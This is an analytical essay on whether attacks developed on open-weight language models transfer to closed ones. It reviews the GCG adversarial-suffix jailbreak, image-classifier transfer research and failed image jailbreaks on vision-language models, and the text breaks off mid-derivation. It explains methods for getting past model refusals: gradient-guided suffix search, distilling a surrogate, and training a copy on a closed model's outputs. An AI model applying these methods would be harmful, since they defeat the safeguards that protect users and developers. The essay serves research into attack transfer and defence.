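# Converging Representations and the Transfer of Attacks from Open-Weight to Closed Models

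## The argument that open weights permanently expose closed models

In a transfer attack, someone develops an attack on one AI model and then uses it against another. Such attacks matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers distribute these models in two very different ways. Companies such as Meta publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. Outsiders can use a *closed model*, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude models, only through its developer's product or programming interface. Most developers of either kind train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Developers of closed models usually add filters, monitoring and account rules. A *closed system* is a closed model together with these additions.

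An attacker can use an open-weight model to develop an attack on a closed one. The attacker downloads the open model to a private machine and runs a search program that tries out alterations to a forbidden request, uses the model's internal calculations to tell which ones weaken the refusal, and keeps those. When the search finds wording that makes the open model comply, the attacker pastes it into the closed product. The lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, list the attack on open models as step 1 and the copying into public chatbots as step 2, and add that "there is no Step 3". *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing an attack takes, still describes this as the typical way to attack a closed model.

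If AI models are coming to represent their inputs in similar ways, an attack developed on an open-weight model may keep working on closed models even though they change every few months. Every open release, whose published weights stay fixed, would then let attackers prepare attacks on closed models that do not exist yet.

### The terms

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about a system. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of it. A *black-box* attacker has little or none, and can often only send inputs and read the outputs. NIST's definition of white-box includes knowledge of the training data, which many publishers of open weights don't release, but researchers (including NIST) routinely use the term for anyone who has the parameters. The parameters matter most because they let an attacker compute *gradients*, which estimate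 how much each small change to the input would push the model towards a chosen output. A black-box attacker has to find useful changes by trial and error, using a service whose operator may be monitoring the queries.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with added noise that people can't see but that makes a classifier mislabel it. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model give help it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks include role-play scenarios, requests in code and strings of near-gibberish, and they need not look innocent to a person.

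An attacker develops an attack on the *surrogate*, or source model, and intends to use it on the *target*. An attack *transfers* when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. Researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a stated judge, human or automatic, counts as successful. A lenient judge can inflate that rate considerably. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that weaker automatic judges often scored an answer as a jailbreak because the model had not refused, even when the answer contained nothing harmful.

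A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces its next word. Such a list, a vector of internal activations, is the model's *representation* of the input. Two models have high *representational similarity* when prompts that are close together in one model's internal space are also close together in the other's. They have high *functional similarity* when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of their internal representations.

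### The 2023 result

Researchers had known for about a decade that adversarial images transfer between classifiers. Language models looked harder to attack automatically. A search program can change a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a whole word or word fragment (a *token*) at once, and earlier attempts at automatic search had mostly failed against models with safety training. Patient, skilled people had written most of the jailbreaks in circulation by hand.

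Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote a program that searched for a suffix, a short string of tokens to append to a harmful request. It scored each candidate by how likely the suffix made the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, on the reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. The program used gradients to shortlist token swaps, tested them, kept the best one, and repeated the process. A single suffix had to work for 25 different harmful requests and on several models at once. The surrogates, the open models used in the search, were two sizes of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and for one of the suffixes also two sizes of Guanaco.

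Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests against five closed models of the day.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
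| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The right-hand column, which made the headlines, counts a request as a success if any of the available suffixes worked, so it describes a persistent attacker. The criterion for Google's PaLM-2 was looser still, because the researchers sampled eight answers per attempt and needed only one to be harmful. Even so, a string developed on small free models made several commercial products comply about a third of the time, when they had almost never complied without it.

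The attack success rate varied widely between models. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised it from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1, slightly lowered it on GPT-4, and barely changed it on Claude 2. Newer models resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, which could mean that safety training was improving, but Zou and colleagues offered another explanation. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a *distilled* copy of GPT-3.5 (distillation is training one model on another's outputs). Work on images had already shown that attacks transfer more easily between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. On this view, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded so often partly because a model trained on its outputs was free to download, while the surrogates included no such model for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by distilling Claude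 and GPT-4 in the same way.

A longer search could also make the attack less effective on closed models. In the run that used all four surrogates, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then declined, while the score on the surrogates kept improving before levelling off. Past a certain point, the search was apparently fitting quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models did not have.

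These numbers come from models that are long out of date, and the researchers, who had warned the companies before publication, expected the printed strings to stop working. Later results are mixed. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that a range of older transfer attacks scored zero against GPT-5, while the newest reached 18.67%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high success rates on closed frontier models for attacks developed on a single open one.

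The 2023 paper mattered beyond its results because it appeared during a dispute over open release. Metz (2023), reporting for *The New York Times*, discussed it alongside Meta's recent decision to let anyone use its model. Critics thought the decision would spread powerful AI with few controls, while Meta said it would speed up progress and help people understand the risks. Metz wrote that the companies could block individual suffixes, but the researchers knew of no way to block them all. "There is no obvious solution," said co-author Zico Kolter. On their project page, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched", pointing to ten years of attempts to stop similar attacks in computer vision.

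That remark concerns the vulnerability of closed models, not the usefulness of open ones for attacking them. A closed model could stay breakable forever even if attacks from open models stopped working on it, for example because its remaining weaknesses were unique to it. NIST does claim that open-weight models are a feasible means of attacking closed systems that offer only an interface, because such suffixes transfer. NIST's statement does not imply that this will last. Angell and colleagues go further, linking jailbreak transfer to the idea that models everywhere are converging on similar representations.

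### The five premises

Put together from these parts, the argument for a permanent exposure has five premises.

1. Attacks are easier to find with full access to a model than without it.
2. An attack found on one model tends to work on other models that share the relevant structure.
3. AI models are converging in that structure.
4. The convergence reaches the safeguards of closed systems.
5. Nobody can recall weights once they are released.

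The conclusion is that open-weight models are permanent surrogates for attacks on closed ones.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. With full access to the smaller Vicuna model, Zou and colleagues found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests. An attacker can do this work offline, where the closed model's operator can't detect it. The surrogate can also be very small. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that attacks developed on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a success rate of 0.15 on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen from the next generation. Both are open models from one family, so the result is better evidence that attacks can be developed with little compute than that they transfer widely. Premise 1 also omits attacks that don't need open weights. NIST describes automated methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another and a third judges the results,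 all through ordinary queries. Closed models would therefore face attacks even without open weights, though open weights make those attacks easier to develop.

The "relevant structure" in premise 2 could mean a model's internal representations or the function it computes. Across 20 open-weight models, Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models with similar representations. But in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simple case, transfer does not require shared representations. If two networks compute the same function through different internal representations, any change to the input damages both equally, but a change made directly to one network's representation will generally not do the same damage to the other. A jailbreak typed into a chat window is a change to the input, so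 functional similarity would be enough for it to transfer. Similar representations may often cause similar behaviour, or be a good sign of it, but the argument needs to explain that link because the evidence usually cited for premise 3 is about representations.

That evidence is known as the *platonic representation hypothesis*. As Angell and colleagues summarise it, models trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Open models will be permanent surrogates for closed ones only if this trend continues and brings models close enough together for attacks to transfer. Two models can grow more alike for years and still differ in the detail that a particular jailbreak exploits.

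Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. Models might represent most subjects in the same way even if each developer's safety training teaches refusal differently. Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts so that refusal would not affect the score, which means their measure cannot show whether the models' refusals are alike. A closed system also has parts that its underlying model lacks. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface explained some of their failed attacks there. They expected little from such filters in the long run, since detectors of adversarial images had all been beaten. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, used their results to argue for classifiers outside the model, which developers can audit and upgrade separately. NIST notes that filters are often language models too and may fail on the same inputs as the model they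 guard. If so, convergence could also extend to the filters, though that would need its own evidence.

Premise 5 is close to a plain fact. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that once weights are out, "they cannot be contained".

### Three senses of "permanent"

People who call the exposure permanent can mean at least three things, and the premises support them unequally.

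The weakest claim is that the file stays available, which follows from premise 5 alone. Availability by itself poses little threat, because an old model is of little use to attackers if attacks developed on it no longer transfer.

A much stronger claim is that a particular open model, say one released this year, stays useful for attacking closed models released later. This claim requires all five premises and a specific form of convergence, in which later closed models stay close to the old open one. Premise 3 does not guarantee that, and may even count against it. If models approach a common endpoint as they improve, an early, weak model stopped well short of it, and each new generation of closed models moves further from that early model. The strongest models could then converge even as old surrogates become less useful for attacking them.

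There is some evidence that attacks developed on an old open model work less well on newer closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) uses an improved search method to make one suffix on a version of Vicuna, then tests it on four closed models. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, it beat earlier methods, but its success rates were still low. The better search evidently did not make up for whatever differences separated Vicuna from the newer models. The comparison cannot identify those differences, because GPT-3.5 is both the oldest of the four and the one whose family supplied Vicuna's training data.

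The third claim is that some current open model will always be close enough. This can remain true even as each individual model becomes outdated. It requires premises 1 to 4 to hold for each new generation, and it also requires an assumption not on the list, that developers will keep publishing weights not far behind the closed frontier. Premise 5 hardly matters here, because new open models keep replacing old ones. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That is a gap in capability, however, and equally capable models can still differ in what gets past their refusals.

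An old surrogate may also not stay outdated, because whoever holds the weights can retrain them. Angell and colleagues trained open models on other open models' answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks developed on the retrained models then transferred better to the models that had supplied the answers. If the same works against closed models, an attacker could make an old open model more similar to a new closed one by training it on answers that the closed model's developer sells to any customer. How similar it could become would depend on the old model's capacity and on whether the developer noticed the answers being collected.

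## Why adversarial images transfer between classifiers

Premise 2 requires that attacks transfer, and most of what researchers know about why they do comes from image classifiers, which assign a label such as "pug" or "viaduct" to a picture. Images suit this research because researchers can measure exactly how much an altered picture differs from the original.

Szegedy and colleagues first examined transfer in 2013, using small pictures of handwritten digits. They tested adversarial examples on networks with a different design and on networks trained on a separate part of the data. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested an explanation for transfer. They argued that the noise that fools a network points in nearly the same direction as the network's weights, so networks that learn similar weights for a task will share the weakness. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that an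 attacker doesn't need a ready-made surrogate. They sent inputs to classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and used adversarial examples from the substitute against the originals.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) review this history in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* and note that most of the earlier work used small, simple datasets. They instead used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

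### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

A *non-targeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose.

Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network, then tested the altered versions on the other four. For the targeted attacks, they hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true one.

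| Surrogate | Other networks give some wrong label | Other networks give the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81–89% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79–88% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–82% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 78–95% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61–81% | 0–1% |

Targeted images always got the chosen label from the surrogate they were made on, so the search worked, but that label didn't carry over to other models. The same gap appeared on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels the researchers didn't know. Clarifai gave 57% of the targeted images made on VGG-16 labels unrelated to their true content, but gave only 2% labels close to the chosen one, as judged by eye.

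Transfer depended heavily on the size of the change. The images in the table differed from the originals by about 23 brightness levels per pixel (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of that size fooled the networks on only 14% to 33% of images, so most of the effect came from the direction of the change. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below two levels, non-targeted images still fooled the surrogate every time but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time.

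Networks also made some of the same mistakes. When an image made on VGG-16 fooled both networks in a pair, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. Catch-all answers such as "jigsaw puzzle" explain some of this, but no single label made up more than 15% of any network's answers, so chance would produce much less agreement. This suggests that networks share the wrong labels nearest to a given image, and that an attacker who wants a distant label has to exploit details of one network.

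Transfer rates between the same two networks could differ by direction. Images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, but images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. Similarity measures normally give one value for each pair of networks, so similarity alone can't explain the difference. Being from the same architecture family didn't help much either, since images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images made on the two deeper ResNets did.

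A jailbreak falls somewhere between the goals of causing any wrong label and causing a specific one. Getting past a refusal is a broad goal like the first, because many different answers count as compliance. Getting a correct and usable answer to one harmful question is a much narrower goal. The image results therefore don't give a single transfer rate to expect from chatbots.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

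Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and its *decision boundary* is the surface where the label changes. An adversarial example lies across the boundary from the original image. If different classifiers put their boundaries in nearly the same places, that would explain why adversarial examples transfer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*.

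Tramèr and colleagues began by counting the directions that lead from a given image across the classifier's decision boundary. The usual attack moves the image along the gradient of the *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Directions only partly aligned with the gradient can also work if the attacker is allowed to move the image far enough. The researchers counted directions at right angles to one another, so that none was a variation on another.

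Let g be the gradient, with length ‖g‖, let ε be the largest change the attacker may make, and let γ be the rise in loss that produces an error. Spending the whole budget straight along the gradient raises the loss by about ε‖g‖. The attacker needs only a fraction of that:

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The paper prints this fraction upside down. That must be a slip, because the reciprocal would mean that a larger budget left the attacker with fewer directions. A direction works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α. In a space of d dimensions, the largest number of such directions at right angles to one another is

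k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so if each is at least α², no more than 1/α² directions fit. To reach that number, one rotates the set until the gradient leans equally towards every direction in it.

Suppose the attacker needs a fifth of the greatest possible rise in loss, so that α = 0.2. Then 1/α² = 25, and 25 perpendicular directions cross the boundary, each about 78 degrees from the gradient. If a tenth is enough, 100 directions do. The calculation assumes that the loss rises at a steady rate over the whole distance. Under that assumption, doubling the budget quadruples the number of directions.

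Tramèr and colleagues then looked for these directions in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing each image to change by up to 5 units of straight-line distance. For a pair of fully connected networks, the simplest design, they found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The adversarial images therefore fill a broad, continuous region rather than isolated pockets.

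Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, had much less in common. The researchers found an average of 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 transferred. An attack straight along the gradient still transferred 68% of the time, so two networks can share the most effective direction and few others.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect, but size can't be the only reason they do. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and two 25-dimensional subspaces placed at random in 784 dimensions would almost certainly meet only at the original image. Networks that share 25 directions must therefore have learned something in common.

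The researchers compared the models' boundaries by moving each test image in a straight line until one model's label changed, doing the same with a second model, and taking the difference between the two distances. They moved the images towards adversarial examples, real images of another class and random points. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions. The models included logistic regression and a support vector machine as well as neural networks, so the agreement wasn't limited to one kind of classifier. The gaps were much larger for attacks made on the support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to their implementation of it.

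In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary lay on average 1.64 units from the image, and a second network's boundary lay 0.32 units from the first. A change of 1.96 units would therefore typically cross both, and the attacks could change the image by up to 5 units. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train a classifier on correctly labeled adversarial examples, widened the gap between the boundaries only to 0.63 units, so a change of 2.27 units would still typically cross both.

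These distances fit what Liu and colleagues saw on photographs. A tiny change that just crosses the surrogate's boundary often doesn't reach the target's, while a larger one crosses both. Nearby boundaries explain targeted transfer less well, because two classifiers can have similar boundaries around the correct label but assign different labels beyond them.

### Shared brittle features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses properties of the data to explain why separately trained classifiers put their boundaries in the same places. The paper defines a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average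 stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature is *non-robust* if such changes can erase or reverse its correlation with the label.

Standard training rewards accuracy alone, so a network learns both patterns that people recognize and patterns they would not notice. Ears and tails help to identify a dog, and some faint pattern may help too. On this account, adversarial noise works by changing the faint patterns. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so noise that fools one network can also fool another.

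Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry real information. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat" in a new training set. To a person, every label in this set looks wrong. They then trained a fresh network on the set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. The fresh network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10% and normal training scored 95.3%. In a harder version, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that ears and tails consistently indicated the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a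 little robust information leaks into the random version. That objection doesn't apply to the fixed version, because robust information could only have lowered the score there.

To study transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same design. This is expected if transfer depends on networks learning the same brittle features. But five designs is a small sample, and a design that learns readily from any data might score well for other reasons.

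Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify well. This supports the view that many attacks transfer because networks share useful features. It also shows that some adversarial examples exploit only the quirks of one network and so don't transfer.

### Gradients, and a result that doesn't fit

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much transfer to expect between two given models. If an attacker makes a small change δ to an image, the target's loss rises by about δ·∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient. The attacker can't compute that gradient, and so spends the budget ε along the surrogate's gradient instead. Substituting this into the formula gives

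rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would have cos θ = 1. The cosine is therefore the share of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

The formula also includes the size of the target's own gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in an image, regardless of which surrogate the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues add a factor that isn't in the formula, which is how much the surrogate's loss would change if it were retrained on new data of the same kind. If the loss would change a lot, the attacker's search can settle on a peak that exists only in that one surrogate.

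The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s and Android malware, with simpler and more complex versions of several types of classifier. Attacks did transfer better between models with better-aligned gradients. Among classifiers of the same type, the simpler versions were harder to attack and on average made better surrogates, even when trained on a fifth of the data. These results may explain why attacks can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. The cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient and the stability of the surrogate's loss.

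The ImageNet results are harder to reconcile with the formula. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of every pair of their five networks, and the averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles. Taken literally, the formula would give a transferred attack between 1% and 4% of the effect of a direct one, yet most of the non-targeted images transferred.

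Liu and colleagues started from a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the five networks' labels across a flat slice of image space, with VGG-16's gradient along one axis and a random direction along the other. The areas where the networks recognised the fish had closely matching outlines. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its area, where it alone got the answer wrong. Adversarial examples in such a hole would need only a tiny change to the original image, but they would not transfer to the other networks.

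*Transferability Reduced Ensemble via Promoting Gradient Diversity and Model Smoothness*, or *TRS* (2021), offers a way to reconcile the two findings. A gradient describes the slope at a single point, so two jagged boundaries can run side by side across the whole space while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Smooth boundaries that run this close together can't differ as much in direction. The paper calls a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by no more than β per unit of distance, so a small β means a smooth model.

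For two β-smooth models, *TRS* proves an upper limit on the probability that a targeted attack transfers:

probability ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, m is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, and B is the size of the largest gradient. S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients anywhere in the input space. The limit applies only when the budget ε is small enough to keep the denominator above zero.

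As S rises from 0 (perpendicular gradients) to 1 (identical directions), the bracket grows only from 1.71 to 2, so perpendicular gradients alone reduce the upper limit only slightly. If the models are jagged, the βε² term reduces the denominator to zero and the limit becomes meaningless. The paper also proves a lower limit on transfer, which it simplifies to C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the lowest cosine between the gradients anywhere and C and k are positive constants. Better-aligned gradients guarantee more transfer, but the guarantee weakens as the models become less smooth.

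*TRS* supports this with groups of MNIST classifiers. A 50-step attack with full access to the group cut its accuracy to zero when training encouraged only perpendicular gradients, but left it at 93% when training also encouraged smoothness. The experiment doesn't isolate transfer, because smoothness also makes each individual classifier harder to fool.

The small cosines on ImageNet may also be more meaningful than they look. These networks typically take about 150,000 numbers per image, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of about 0.003. The networks' gradients had cosines several times larger, although the comparison is rough because neighbouring pixels vary together. The attack also took 100 steps, and the gradient changed direction along the way, so the cosine at the original image describes only the first step. Gradient alignment seems to predict transfer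 well for small, smooth classifiers. For large networks, the position of the decision boundary looks more informative, though Liu and colleagues' plots of it come from a single photograph.

### Transfer rates under uniform testing

Since 2016, researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making adversarial images transfer better, usually claiming to beat earlier ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and reran them under common conditions. They used 1,000 images, capped the change at 16 brightness levels per pixel, and developed most of the attacks on a ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images that each classifier got wrong under five non-targeted methods. ViT is a vision transformer, which is quite different in design from the convolutional ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

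| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM: repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM: adds momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM: also uses gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| MEF: looks for flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS: random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

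Two methods published as improvements, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, transferred worse than the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers tested a new method against weak methods or methods of a different kind. They also note that several studies tested images at a higher numerical precision than an ordinary image file can store, although a real attacker would usually have to save the image first.

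Their success rate also needs careful interpretation because it counts every wrong label, including mistakes the classifier would have made without an attack. The adversarially trained classifier got about 40% of images wrong under both the weakest method and a much stronger one, so most of that figure is probably its ordinary error rate. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only images both models had classified correctly before the attack.

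Targeted transfer is no longer rare between undefended classifiers. L2T, a method that learns how to combine image transformations during the attack, used only ResNet-50 to make images that seven other undefended classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label at rates between 41.5% and 93.6%. Its success rate was below 3% against four of the five defences in the benchmark. OPS did worse than L2T on the undefended classifiers but reached at least 36% against every defence. The near-zero rates of 2016 were therefore partly due to the search methods of the time, as Liu and colleagues already suspected when they raised the rates by attacking several surrogates at once.

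Transfer rates are an imperfect measure of convergence because they also depend on the attack method. Between the same ResNet-50 and the same ViT, non-targeted success ranged from 7.5% to 90.6% depending on the method. A rising rate can therefore result from better attacks even if the models are as different as before, and a low rate can mean that nobody has found an effective attack yet.

### What happens if classifiers grow more alike

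If two classifiers' boundaries move closer together, an attack needs less overshoot, and smaller changes should transfer.

The brittle-features account predicts that transfer should rise if models converge on the same faint patterns. But if they converge on features such as ears and tails, and rely less on faint patterns as they improve, transfer could fall even as the models grow more alike. The gradient formula allows the same outcome, because a smaller gradient in the target can outweigh better alignment with the surrogate. All these accounts also concern how models respond to altered images near the decision boundary, where two models can differ even if they treat ordinary images alike.

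Tramèr and colleagues asked whether attacks transfer in general between any two models that are both accurate on a task and both easy to fool. They proved a version of this for some tasks. In one experiment, they had models tell 3s from 7s and shifted each digit along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, a direction they computed without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. A fully connected network dropped from 99.3% to 43%, while a convolutional network dropped less, from 99.9% to 76%. They concluded that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for this task would share this weakness.

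The law failed when they altered two pixels in the centre of every image. In a 3, one pixel had a positive value and the other a negative value, while in a 7 both had the same sign, so the product of the two identified the digit perfectly. A linear classifier can't use a product, so it went on relying on the rest of the picture, while the quadratic classifier relied on the product. Small changes still fooled both models. Ordinary gradient noise fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred, whereas more than 60% of attacks had transferred on the original images.

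Both classifiers were trained on the same images, had access to the same pixels, and were easy to fool. These similarities did not settle whether attacks would transfer, because each model relied on different evidence. Anyone claiming that convergence brings transfer therefore has to show that the models converge on the same exploitable evidence, since similar training data and accuracy are not enough. The example rules out a universal law, but it doesn't show how often exceptions occur, because the researchers planted the two-pixel clue themselves and left open whether natural datasets contain anything like it.

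It also gave Tramèr and colleagues some hope for defence, since a developer might be able to block transferred attacks on a model that remains vulnerable to direct ones. But they cautioned that an attacker who can query the target may be able to train a close enough copy of it, as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitutes, and attacks on the copy would exploit the target's own weaknesses.

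## Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

By 2024, attacks using altered photographs had transferred between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks had transferred between language models. *Vision-language models*, which answer written questions about pictures, accept both kinds of input. Two research groups found that image jailbreaks worked on the surrogate model but on almost no other models, even though images had looked like the easier route because pixels suit automatic search better than tokens do.

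The leading explanation distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. If it is right, the convergence in premise 3 matters far more for some attacks than for others.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Many open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called a *projector* converts them into vectors the language model can accept in place of words, and the language model writes the answer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 such models, including 18 they built themselves, looking for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

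They ran this search on 30 models, varying the vision encoder, the language model, its safety training, the starting image and the harmful texts used in the search. The image always jailbroke the surrogate, usually within 500 steps, but never transferred to another model, even one that shared the surrogate's vision encoder or language model.

Using several surrogates had helped with classifiers but didn't help here. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. The search also took about as many steps for eight models as for one, so the extra surrogates barely constrained it.

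The researchers then attacked models closely related to the surrogate. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were, and the surrogate's own answers under attack scored about 87.5%.

| Surrogate | Target | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on one dataset | Same starting weights, extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Model after one pass through its training data | Same model after three passes | About 40%, against 30% without the attack |
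| Model whose projector and language model trained together | Same starting weights, but the projector trained alone first | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives of the target | The ninth | Near the maximum, except when the projector had trained alone first |

The failures in the last two rows suggest that transfer depends on the projector. When the projector is first trained alone, the language model later learns to work with a different projector, and that was enough to block the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. They failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but did not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

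Niu and colleagues had earlier reported successful attacks, but they counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success and didn't report the success rate without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published example requests to the same target without an image and got nearly the same harmful answer.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, studied Chameleon, which has no separate projector. It instead converts images into tokens and processes them together with text tokens in one network. Images made on the smaller Chameleon had no effect on the larger one. They raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6, a model from another family, from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best text suffix made on the same surrogate raised it to 41.3%.

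Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of attacking Chameleon. Its conversion of images into tokens blocks gradients, so the researchers used a smooth approximation to search for attack images. When they restored the normal conversion, one type of image fell from 70% success to zero on Chameleon, so its failure on other models reveals little about transfer. Another type kept a 47.5% success rate on Chameleon but added only about one point on LLaVA, which is better evidence that the images were specific to Chameleon.

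### Two networks with the same function

Gupta and colleagues explain these results with a deliberately simple model. A network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and then takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network uses the same representation after an invertible linear transformation Q, such as a rotation, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

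φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

Its output is w̃·φ̃(x) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x), so the two networks give the same answer to every input.

If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks' outputs therefore change by the same amount whatever Q is, and the attack transfers perfectly. This result is almost true by definition, and it requires the networks to agree on every input, including those nobody would normally send. Real models agree only approximately, and mostly on ordinary inputs.

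Suppose the attacker adds δ to the representation instead of the input. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w̃·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). The harm is the same only if Q preserves the component of δ along w. This is true for every δ only if the two networks have identical weights, w̃ = w.

To see how much harm survives otherwise, let the attacker choose the most damaging δ of a given length, which points along w. The share of the harm that transfers is then

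R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

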